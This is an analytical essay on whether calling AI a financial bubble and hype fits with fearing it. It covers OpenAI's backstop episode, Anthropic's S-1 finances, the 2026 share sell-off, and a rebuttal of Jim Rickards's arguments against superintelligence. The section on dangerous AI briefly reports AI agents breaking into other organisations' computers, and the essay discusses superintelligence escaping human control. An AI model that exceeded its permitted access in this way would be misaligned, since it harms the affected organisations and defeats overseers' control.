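The argument over who would pay peaked in November 2025, when OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop." Blaze Media quoted her explanation that a guarantee "can drop the cost of financing" and increase the loan-to-value ratio, the share of an asset's value that a company can borrow. Lenders charge less and lend more when someone else has promised to cover their losses.

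She soon said that "backstop" had been the wrong word. Sam Altman went further on 6 November, writing in a post that Bloomberg reported, "Taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad business decisions." The next day, Trump administration officials said anonymously that a backstop was not under consideration, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

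The denials were hard to reconcile with OpenAI's letter to the White House of 27 October. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, listed the company's requests in her own letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). OpenAI had asked the administration to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres. It had also suggested providing grants or loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president support industries vital to national defence. Warren noted that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three times its revenue.

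So Horowitz and Warren, who agree on little, were both right that OpenAI wanted public help. Altman could truthfully say that a tax credit is not a bailout, but a guarantee would have moved risk from lenders to taxpayers. In the worked example, if lenders had supplied $400 billion of the $1,000 billion and the firms turned out to be worth $300 billion, shareholders would get nothing and lenders would lose $100 billion. With a 70% chance of this, a full guarantee would cost taxpayers $70 billion on average, before counting the superintelligence outcome. The guarantee would reduce investors' expected losses without making the firms worth more.

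The case against bailouts is the populists' best financial argument, and it doesn't depend on whether AI works. Progressives in the House of Representatives had also drafted a resolution against AI bailouts by October 2026, according to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*. A company's request for a loan guarantee shows that it wants cheaper loans, as nearly every company does, and perhaps that private lenders think its plans are risky.

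### AI companies' finances in late 2026

Much better evidence became available a year later, when Anthropic had to disclose its finances. On 26 October 2026 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company must submit before it sells shares to the public.

*Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of the year. About $72.4 billion of that was a non-cash charge, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, so the total doesn't show how fast the company was burning cash. Anthropic had raised money in return for rights to future shares. As its valuation rose, those rights became more valuable, and the company had to record the increase as a loss. The biggest number in the case for a bubble was therefore mostly a result of investors' enthusiasm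 for Anthropic, which may have been excessive, though the loss isn't evidence that it was.

The business itself lost $693 million from operations in those six months, on revenue of $16.3 billion, up from less than $1.2 billion in the same period a year earlier. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million, its first in the six quarters the filing covers. This is evidence against Zitron's theory that AI companies can't cover even the cost of running their models. In 2025, he calculated that Anthropic was spending slightly more on Amazon's cloud service alone than it received in revenue. In the first half of 2026, its total spending on computing and infrastructure was about 55% of revenue.

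None of this establishes that Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. At its second-quarter revenue, Anthropic would need more than 17 years to take in that much. The company is betting on a lot more growth, but it acknowledges in the filing that its growth rate "may not be sustainable".

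OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times. This figure, also called a run rate, combines active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so it is not money earned over a year, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* explains. It is unaudited and came from unnamed people, and Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's actual third-quarter revenue was reportedly about $10 billion, a yearly pace of $40 billion.

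OpenAI has also committed to spending around $750 billion on computing by the end of the decade. To cover that from sales over four years, it would need to average nearly $190 billion a year, almost four times its current run rate, before paying its staff. Mallaby and Patterson had already suggested in *The AI Bubble + The Productivity Paradox + India’s AI Summit* that the risk was an OpenAI bubble rather than a broad AI bubble. The two companies' results fit that view fairly well, though a failure at OpenAI would also hurt the chipmakers and cloud companies that depend on its orders.

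Horowitz's column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, written a year after the backstop affair, is mainly about these connections. Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund count of 14 deals since 2023, which involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt. These are circular deals like those ZeroHedge complained about in November 2025. He also cites an estimate by the research firm Gartner that data-centre owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. They would need less revenue if investors accepted a smaller return, but the amount would still be enormous.

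His strongest evidence is the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt. The cloud company owed about $50 billion and had become so risky that this insurance cost about 13% of the insured sum each year. This evidence is much stronger than his comparison of OpenAI to a Ponzi scheme, and it doesn't depend on the claim that nobody wants AI.

The effect on earnings is clearest among the companies that sell AI. The NDTV Profit columnist thinks AI differs from most bubbles because its leading companies' real earnings have jumped, which has kept their valuations moderate by the usual measures. But if those earnings come from customers' capital spending, they could vanish when the spending stops. It is harder to tell how much the ordinary businesses that buy AI have gained. Anthropic's sales show what these businesses are willing to pay, but a company can spend heavily on a tool for years before finding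 out whether it has raised profits.

#### The market fall since October

AI shares peaked in early October 2026. ABC 10 News San Diego's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) describes a "wipeout" in shares tied to data centres on 5 November. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of 10% from a recent high, after midterm voters backed limits on data centres. Later that month, the Nasdaq lost another 5.28% in one day. By then, the seven largest technology companies had lost more than $4 trillion of market value in about six weeks, according to an AFP analysis in The Standard's *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?*.

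By 1 December, Oracle's shares had fallen 70% from their peak just over a year earlier. An index of chipmakers was down 45% and Nvidia nearly 40%. But McGeever (2026) pointed out in *Is the AI bubble deflating, or bursting?* that the S&P 500 had not yet closed 20% below its high, the usual definition of a bear market. It was trading at 19.5 times the past year's earnings, in line with its 30-year average. On 4 December, after the news about OpenAI's revenue, Oracle fell another 9.4%. Joseph Brusuelas, an economist at the consulting firm RSM, still thought the bubble was "deflating" rather than bursting, according to NDTV Profit's *US Stocks Slide On Tech Worries, Weak Payrolls Data*.

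Rickards and Horowitz deserve some credit for this. They warned about AI valuations in 2025, and heeding them would have helped anyone who bought Oracle near its peak. But investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates at the time, and that can lower a share's price even if the earlier price was reasonable.

Some statistical evidence also points to a bubble. McGeever describes a study by academics at Cambridge and the London Business School, who used language models to read 795,964 articles from The Economist and build a monthly bubble index. They put the probability that American shares were in a bubble at the end of September as high as 97%, above the figure for the peak of the dot-com boom. The same study found that financial journalists overstate the risk of a crash. Their articles implied a 20% chance, on average, of a major crash within six months, when the true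 frequency was about 5.7%. However, unusually intense warnings did tend to precede poor returns, especially for technology shares. That suggests ignoring the usual gloom of a blog like ZeroHedge but taking it somewhat seriously when nearly everybody else is gloomy too.

### What a crash would do to AI research

The history of railways and the internet only partly supports fears like Bannon's. Trains were already running in 1845 and websites already worked in 2000, so people kept using them after the crashes. But nobody has built a superintelligence, and if doing so takes many more years of expensive research, a crash could end the funding before anyone succeeds.

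Kyle Rodda, an analyst at Capital.com, said that the autumn's market falls reflected investors' fear that weak AI revenue would lead to "a pullback in investment and a flatter trajectory for future growth", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target*. OpenAI had already scaled down its latest funding round, from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

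AI also went through a smaller crash in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed and the field lost much of its funding. Research continued, but progress was slow for years. AI chips go out of date within a few years, while railway track lasts for decades, so the survivors of an AI crash would inherit a less durable asset.

The valuation claim and the danger claim are therefore compatible but not independent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a dangerous superintelligence within 20 years is 10% if funding continues and 4% if there is a crash. Someone who thinks a crash is 70% likely should put the overall chance at 5.8%. If he becomes certain of a crash, he should lower it to 4%. He could stop worrying altogether only if he thought a crash would end the research for good.

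A crash probably wouldn't end the pursuit of superintelligence soon. OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter. Anthropic had a similar sum in June, before it raised at least $81 billion more by selling shares in November. Neither company could meet its computing commitments from savings, but either could pay for a great deal of research while weaker rivals failed. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the work of building better AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company with that plan might cut almost everything else before it cut research on self-improvement.

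Governments could also replace the private investors, as ZeroHedge predicted in 2025. Horowitz reports that Trump has floated a federal stake in Nvidia. If the federal government kept paying for AI, shareholders could lose most of their money with little effect on the pace of research.

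## Can AI be incapable of thought and still threaten humanity?

A crash in AI shares wouldn't rule out a dangerous superintelligence, but a claim about the machines themselves might conflict with warnings about one. For example, someone who says that superintelligence will never exist can't consistently warn that it will rule us.

The views that AI is hype and that it is a threat contradict each other less than they seem to. A person who thinks superintelligence is 95% likely to be impossible can still worry about the other 5%, just as people insure houses that they don't expect to burn down. A person can also consistently fear machines while denying that they think. Jim Rickards says that "AI is just math" with no human brain inside it, according to Financial Sense's *How AI May Escalate Geopolitical Conflicts*, a write-up of an interview with him. But a chess program is also just maths,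 and it beats every grandmaster. If thought means conscious experience, a machine could have none and still outwit us. To be reassuring, a sceptic would have to claim that nobody will ever build a superintelligence, not just that machines can't think.

Rickards also makes that claim. His July 2025 article, published a few months before Steve Bannon promoted his work on *War Room*, is the populist right's fullest argument for it. The article cites a mathematical law, spoiled training data, an energy shortage, machines' lack of common sense and an Apple paper.

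### The law of conservation of information

Rickards says a "Law of Conservation of Information in Search" proves that AI can only find information that already exists. He cites no source, but the name matches *Conservation of Information in Search*, a 2009 paper by the philosopher and mathematician William Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks. The paper traces the idea to the physicist Léon Brillouin, who wrote in the 1950s that a computing machine "does not create any new information". It also builds on the "no free lunch" theorems, which computer scientists proved in the 1990s.

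Dembski's main interest was biology. He announced the paper in *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature* (Dembski, 2009), where "ID" is intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than unguided evolution does. More recently, he applied the same principle to computers and stressed that AI is a tool and not a mind, according to Mind Matters' *Information, Evolution & AI* (2025). None of this makes the theorem false, and its arithmetic is sound.

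According to the theorem, no search method does better on average than random guessing unless it uses information about the problem. Dembski and Marks give the example of a combination lock with five wheels, each numbered from zero to nine, which has 100,000 possible combinations. A person who tries eight of them has an 8 in 100,000 chance of opening the lock, however he picks them. If he learns that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and his chance rises to 8 in 3,125, which is 32 times as high.

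Dembski and Marks call this gain "active information" and measure it in bits. If *p* is the chance of success without the tip and *q* is the chance with it, the active information is log₂(*q*/*p*). The tip about even digits makes success 32 (2⁵) times as likely, so it is worth five bits. A search that does much better than guesswork must have got this information from some source.

But they need not come from a person who already knows the answer. Dembski and Marks mention that a safecracker can listen to the tumblers, which would let him open a safe without being told the combination. A machine that runs experiments, or checks whether each step of a proof is valid, gets information in much the same way. The paper also says that the law doesn't prevent better-than-average results on a particular class of problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) goes further and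 argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, which neural networks are well suited to exploit. If so, average performance over every conceivable problem is a poor guide to performance on the problems AI will face.

The theorem also applies to people. A chemist who knows nothing about a problem can't beat random guessing either. Rickards says that new knowledge comes from human creativity, but the mathematics has no exception for it, so if the law stopped computers from discovering anything, it would stop people too.

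In a subtler version of his argument, one might say that a computer's output was there all along because it follows from the program and its inputs. Kolmogorov complexity, a standard measure of information, supports this by defining the information in an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a learning procedure, both of which are short. By this measure, it hardly learned anything, even though it became better than any human player.

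In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) think this result shows a fault in the measure. Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long the computation takes, so by this measure a theorem adds no information for anyone who knows the axioms. They propose measuring epiplexity instead, which is the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data. In the Game of Life, a grid simulation with very simple rules, some patterns move and collide like objects. An observer with unlimited computing power could ignore these patterns and calculate every square, but any other observer learns something useful by noticing them.

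On this account, computation alone can produce knowledge that nobody had before, as it always has in mathematics. Finzi and colleagues don't claim that a model's knowledge will be useful for any particular task, and their measure can't be used to determine whether superintelligence is possible. But Rickards was wrong to claim he had a proof that it is impossible.

### Data, energy and common sense

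Rickards also argues that AI is spoiling the text it learns from. Companies train language models on much of the internet, and a growing part of the internet is the output of earlier models. If the errors in that output enter the training set, later models will learn them and add their own. He concludes that the machines are "getting dumber not smarter".

This could be a problem, especially in subjects where answers are hard to check. But a company can throw away computer programs that fail their tests and proofs that have gaps. AlphaZero trained entirely on AI-generated games without harm because the rules determined who won. Rickards accepts that careful curation would help. His objection is about cost, since curation takes experts and so reduces the value of AI.

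He also contradicts his claim that training on AI output inevitably makes models worse. In the same article, he says that newer AI systems can outperform those of the big companies by training on the big systems' output, which he calls "a shortcut to high performance". That is a decent reason to expect meagre profits.

Energy may be a more serious constraint. Rickards says that small gains in performance require exponentially more energy and that AI is fast approaching practical limits. He gives no figures, so it is hard to tell how close he thinks those limits are. If he is right, progress could slow for a long time. But the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so general intelligence does not inherently require a power station. Engineers may take a very long time to match the brain's efficiency, but Rickards needs a reason to think they never will.

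On common sense, Rickards argues that nobody can program "abductive logic", the ability to infer the most likely explanation from incomplete evidence. He describes an experiment in which an AI system and children aged three to seven had to draw a circle with a ruler, a teapot or an irrelevant object such as a stove. The system chose the ruler, because rulers and compasses are both drawing instruments. The children traced the bottom of the teapot. Rickards doesn't name the study or the system, but he is sure the result "will not vary in future contests".

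One contest can't establish that about every future system. Nor does anyone have to program common sense by hand. AlphaZero learned its strategies through a procedure its engineers wrote.

### Apple's puzzles

The Apple paper is Rickards's best evidence because it reports experiments on the kind of AI he criticises. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of working before they answer. It used four puzzles because their difficulty could be raised one step at a time, and a simulator checked each move.

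The best-known puzzle is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three disks take 7 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river in a small boat. The researchers took 25 samples per model at each level of difficulty, and compared models such as Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without the extra reasoning.

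On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions of the models did as well as the reasoning versions or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty, but both kinds of model failed completely on hard ones. As the reasoning models approached the point of failure, they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of room left. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help, and they still failed at roughly the same size of puzzle. Claude made about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but failed a river-crossing puzzle that can be solved in 11.

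Rickards quotes the paper accurately but draws a stronger conclusion from it. He says AI is reaching limits of logic that "brute force computing power cannot overcome". Shojaee and colleagues say only that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers", and they acknowledge that puzzles are "a narrow slice" of reasoning.

Others doubted even the weaker conclusion. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely with Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) pointed out that the river puzzles with six or more pairs are impossible if the boat holds only three people, yet the researchers counted these cases as failures by the models. He also argued that the answers to the larger Hanoi puzzles were too long for the models to write out. At about ten tokens (short chunks of text) per move, a solution for 15 disks would take roughly 330,000 tokens, and the models could write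 at most 64,000. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the solution instead, several models did very well, though he admits that he ran too few trials to be confident.

The length of the answers can't fully explain the failures. Listing the moves for eight disks takes only about 2,550 tokens, and by Lawsen's own calculation the models had room for 12 or 13 disks, but most failed before nine. He suggests that they stopped early because they were bad at estimating how much room they had.

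Later experiments count against this. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still had trouble at around eight disks. Two copies of the model working together struggled with as few as four disks and often moved them back and forth endlessly. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens, which they never used up, and concluded that token limits were not the main problem. Lawsen was right about the river puzzle, though. Once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs, as long as the boat held four.

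So the failure was partly real. A model could write a correct program for the Tower of Hanoi but make mistakes when carrying out the steps itself, which is a good reason not to trust it with a long series of exact steps. But most people would also make a mistake in 1,023 moves, and a system that can write and run a program doesn't have to work out each move itself. The experiments found a weakness in the models of 2025, but Rickards had no grounds for calling it permanent.

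### Results since Rickards wrote

Sam Altman had predicted that AI would produce "novel insights" by 2026, which Rickards called nonsense. At the time, AI systems were scoring about 5% at best on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the first was on 50 problems and the second was on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Mathematicians also already know the answers, so a high score is evidence of skill rather than of discovery.

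There is now some evidence of discovery too. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many came with proofs that software can check, but OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). If even one manuscript is both correct and new, Rickards is wrong about what computers can find. It is harder to credit a machine with a discovery in the laboratory sciences. When Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover an enzyme system, a group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

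Models can also complete much longer software tasks than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models that Apple's researchers tested, at 60 minutes. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. That figure is uncertain because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a model that fails half the time still needs a lot of supervision.

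ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing what Rickards means by common sense, because it puts the player in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules. People can solve all of them. The best AI score was about 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It scored 99.9% with extra features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view, but the lower figure is the fair comparison. The foundation, which runs the test, doesn't claim Astra has general intelligence.

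These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that the machines are getting dumber, but they don't show that superintelligence is close, or even possible. The tests consist of well-defined problems with automatically scored answers, while much of the hardest human work is deciding which problem to solve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A score that has risen rapidly from 5% to 97.6% also can't rise much further on the same test, and nobody knows how much more the underlying ability will grow.

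A better skeptic than Rickards would therefore ask how anyone is supposed to build a superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, complains that people who warn about it never explain this. He compares them to a speaker at a bioethics conference who lectures on fences for a cloned tyrannosaur without saying why anyone will soon be able to clone one. The demand is fair, though some of Newport's evidence is now out of date, such as his claim that the best coding models struggled to consistently produce anything more advanced than basic demos.

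One of his readers, a safety researcher, agreed in the comments that language models won't lead to superintelligence but said this was no reason to stop discussing superintelligence. He argued that human brains use some physical process to do things language models can't, and that if engineers discover the process, they can run it faster and on a larger scale. Another reader answered that mind-reading ought to be physically possible too, but that we are nowhere near it.

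I.J. Good and Alan Turing worried about thinking machines long before anyone could build one, so uncertainty about the method is not new. The second reader's reply is a good reason to expect a long wait. But Rickards said "never", so he must rule out every method anyone might invent, and his best evidence is about the methods of 2025.

### Dangerous without being intelligent

Even if Rickards were right about superintelligence, AI could do enormous harm. According to Penguin Random House's description, his book *MoneyGPT* warns that AI will work exactly as its makers intended and that people will rely on it too much.

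Rickards's financial example is a stock-market crash. An investor who sells his shares, holds cash and waits for prices to settle may be acting sensibly. But if every fund leaves the decision to software that follows the same strategy, they will all sell at once and nobody will buy. Rickards calls this the fallacy of composition, because what works for one investor can be ruinous when everybody does it. He told Financial Sense that human specialists on the trading floor once had the judgement to buy when others panicked, but that automated systems have largely replaced them. The collapse in the book's scenario involves market manipulation by hedge-fund traders, a Chinese cyber-warfare unit and fake announcements by central bankers.

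The argument is plausible, although it may depend less on the programs' lack of common sense than Rickards thinks. People have panicked together in many crashes, and even a highly capable program might sell if it predicted that all the others would. The danger comes from the programs being fast and alike, and making each one more capable wouldn't necessarily help.

Common sense matters more in Rickards's nuclear examples, which come from 1983. The Soviet Union had a crude computer system called VRYAN that compared the two superpowers' strength, and its results suggested that the United States might strike first. When NATO rehearsed a nuclear attack, the Soviets mistook the exercise for a real one and prepared to retaliate. By his account, an American general, Leonard Perroots, ended the crisis by cutting the exercise short.

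The Soviet early-warning system also gave a false alarm that year, reporting five incoming American missiles because of sunlight on clouds. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds and knew that the system had technical flaws, so he disobeyed his orders and didn't report a launch.

Neither machine was at all intelligent, yet trusting either could have killed millions of people. Rickards concludes that nobody should put AI in the "nuclear kill chain", the series of decisions that leads to a launch. His examples are somewhat selective, since he picked two occasions when a person made the right decision, and people have also made the decisions that started every war. But they are good evidence for keeping a person in the chain who can overrule the machine.

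An AI system can also do harm by exceeding the limits that people thought they had set. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

All of this supports limiting how AI is used. Governments could ban AI from launch decisions, require a person to approve certain actions, or halt trading when prices fall too fast. None of these measures depends on whether AI can think. Rickards even accepts part of the claim that AI is dangerous, because a nuclear war that began with a false alarm might destroy much of humanity. But his argument doesn't support the idea that machines will dominate us, since VRYAN couldn't have stopped anyone from switching it off.

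Better AI would ease Rickards's fear and worsen the fear of superintelligence. Machines with common sense would be less likely to mistake sunlight for missiles, but they would also be harder to outwit. A law that kept people in charge of nuclear weapons might satisfy Rickards but not Bannon, who wants the technology itself stopped.

### Which claims fit together?

The table sorts some common pairs of claims. A compatible pair needs no further explanation, a strained pair needs an extra premise, and a contradictory pair contains at least one false claim.

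| AI as hype | AI as threat | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares are overpriced | Superintelligence could end human control | Compatible | Prices can be wrong whatever the machines become |
| AI has no conscious thoughts | AI could outwit and overpower people | Compatible | Winning may not require consciousness |
| AI lacks common sense | AI could help to start a nuclear war | Compatible | The lack of common sense is what makes it dangerous |
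| Superintelligence will probably never exist | Governments should prohibit it | Compatible | A small chance of a disaster can justify a precaution |
| Today's AI cannot reason | Superintelligence is a few years away | Strained | Something would have to change very quickly |
| The people building AI are incompetent | They are about to build a superintelligence | Strained | Incompetent people usually fail at hard things |
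| AI can never discover anything new | AI will invent weapons that no human could | Contradictory | Such a weapon would be a discovery |
| Superintelligence will never exist | Superintelligence will rule us | Contradictory | It can't rule anyone without existing |

Someone who thinks that today's AI can't reason might expect researchers to switch to a different kind of AI that can. Bannon could say that the builders he calls incompetent only need to make a system good enough to improve itself, after which their abilities would hardly matter. A person who holds one of the contradictory pairs couldn't reconcile the two claims by adding a premise. He would have to drop one of them or replace "never" with "probably not".

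## If the companies' warnings are a sales pitch, can they still be true?

Most people can't judge whether anyone will ever build a superintelligence, so they rely on people who work on AI, many of whom own shares in AI companies. Critics on both the left and the right have concluded that the companies' warnings are really advertising, because a machine that could end the world must be very powerful, and that appeals to investors.

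Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT who studies automation, made this argument to Salon in 2025. He said many of the industry's warnings were effectively marketing, because talk of superintelligence helps the companies raise money and gives them status. But he also said that AGI, which he had once thought might arrive within 60 years, might come sooner because the technology had improved.

Jon Stokes is more specific about the motives in Blaze Media's magazine, where he writes that Sam Altman reportedly stands to make billions when OpenAI declares that it has reached AGI. On this view, Altman is predicting his own enrichment when he says that AI might soon do 30 to 40% of the tasks in the economy. Stokes sees a similar motive behind Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Stokes has interests too, since his start-up sells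 AI writing tools and he belongs to a camp that wants anyone to be able to run and modify AI. That camp would suffer if the government licensed only a few companies. These motives alone don't make his claims or the executives' predictions false.

Stokes's examples are forecasts about jobs, and the claim that a product can do everyone's work is good advertising. It is stranger to advertise that the product may kill everyone, because a machine that escapes human control would be worthless to shareholders. That warning helps to sell shares only if investors are impressed by the power and ignore the danger. Perhaps they do. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic shares in November 2026, a few weeks after the company warned them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

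That warning appeared in Anthropic's S-1 filing. Its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). The length reveals little, since the quantum-computing company Quantinuum used 50,400 words and nobody thinks its computers threaten human survival. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, noted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly list many risks. They do so partly because shareholders who lose money may sue over a risk the company left out.

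Anthropic therefore had a legal motive to warn as well as a commercial one. It even presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Warnings may be good for business overall, but the company also told investors that its public positions on safety could lead to investigations and lose it government contracts, as Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports.

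### Critics who repeat the hype

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, thinks critics of technology often help companies sell it. He calls this "criti-hype", a term that Vice's *cyber big tech wants you to think ai will kill us all* applies to fears about AI. The critic accepts the company's account of what its product will do and adds only that this would be terrible. Steve Bannon did this in June 2025, when he repeated the executives' talk of a "Big Bang" for AI and demanded that someone stop it.

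Vinsel also complains, according to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that scholars who say they care about the harms of technology tend to study whatever is new and fashionable, even if few people use it yet and it hasn't hurt anyone. This is a good warning for someone choosing a research topic, but it is less useful for catastrophic risk, because scholars would have to study a world-ending disaster before it happened. It also fits AI less well now that hundreds of millions of people use it and AI agents have broken into other organisations' computers.

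In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, the blogger internetofbugs, who is skeptical of superintelligence, explains how fear of it could benefit Silicon Valley even if the people spreading that fear want a ban. Suppose everyone accepts that a hostile superintelligence would kill us. No government could ban it everywhere, the blogger argues, or detect a secret project the way it can detect a nuclear test. Only another superintelligence could defend us, so our side had better build one first, and nobody should slow it down with complaints about deepfakes or chatbots that harm teenagers.

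Politicians do use the fear of China in this way. NPR reported that Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying it could help China. But the argument assumes that our side could control its own superintelligence. Campaigners for a ban usually deny this, and if they are right, winning the race would only determine which country lost control first. The blogger has shown that someone could misuse the warning, which is a reason to give it carefully.

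### Moats and donors

Bannon's version of the marketing argument, which he gave NPR in September 2026, is that new rules could give the largest labs a "moat". For example, if a law required $50 million of safety testing for each new model, Anthropic, which took in $16.3 billion in half a year, could easily pay. A start-up with $20 million in the bank would have to give up, leaving Anthropic with one fewer competitor.

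Bannon made this charge just after Amodei had called for slower development of the most powerful models, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. A joint slowdown could also suit all three men financially. Each of their companies spends vast sums because the others do, and an agreement to spend less might work somewhat like a cartel.

So the suspicion is reasonable, but we can need a rule even if the companies asking for it would profit. Drug companies benefit when regulators keep rivals' untested medicines off the market, and patients benefit too. Legislators could also exempt small companies, or write rules that apply only to the largest models. Bannon needs an answer of this kind too, since he wants regulation and has suggested an agency like the Atomic Energy Commission.

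*You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports a different charge, made in November 2025 by David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to frighten the public. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who traces much of the funding for work on existential risk to a few donors, including the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and the convicted fraudster Sam Bankman-Fried. Moskovitz's organisation, Open Philanthropy, replied that it supports nonpartisan work on both AI's enormous potential and its unprecedented risks.

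Sacks argued that the money had worked, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, against 39% of Americans. But the two countries differ in many ways besides Moskovitz's spending. A defender of the donors also pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, not the dangers these donors emphasise. The funding also doesn't show that the donors' warnings are false, since rich people sometimes pay to publicise true claims.

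Sacks's charge is hard to reconcile with Acemoglu's. Acemoglu thinks talk of superintelligence helps the AI companies, while Sacks thinks it has turned the public against their product. Both could be right if investors and voters react to the same warning in opposite ways, but then the warning is a much riskier way to advertise than the marketing argument implies.

### How much should a motive count?

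If a company's warning about AI is also marketing, that can make the warning weak evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

Suppose that, before hearing from any company, someone thinks there is a 10% chance that superintelligence is a real danger. The companies have a motive to exaggerate, so they would probably warn us in either case. Say the chance of a warning is 90% if the danger is real and 60% if it isn't. In 1,000 such situations, the danger would be real in 100, and the companies would warn in 90 of those. They would also warn in 540 of the 900 situations without danger. Of the 630 warnings, 90 would be correct, so a warning should raise the person's estimate from 10% to about 14%.

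The important number is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. Here it is 0.9 divided by 0.6, or 1.5. The table compares this with the ratios for other speakers. All the probabilities are invented.

| Who gives the warning | Chance of warning if the danger is real | Chance of warning if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | A 10% belief becomes |
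|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company with no motive to exaggerate | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 50% |
| A company with a motive to exaggerate | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 14% |
| A company that always warns | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| Someone who loses money by warning | 0.4 | 0.1 | 4 | 31% |

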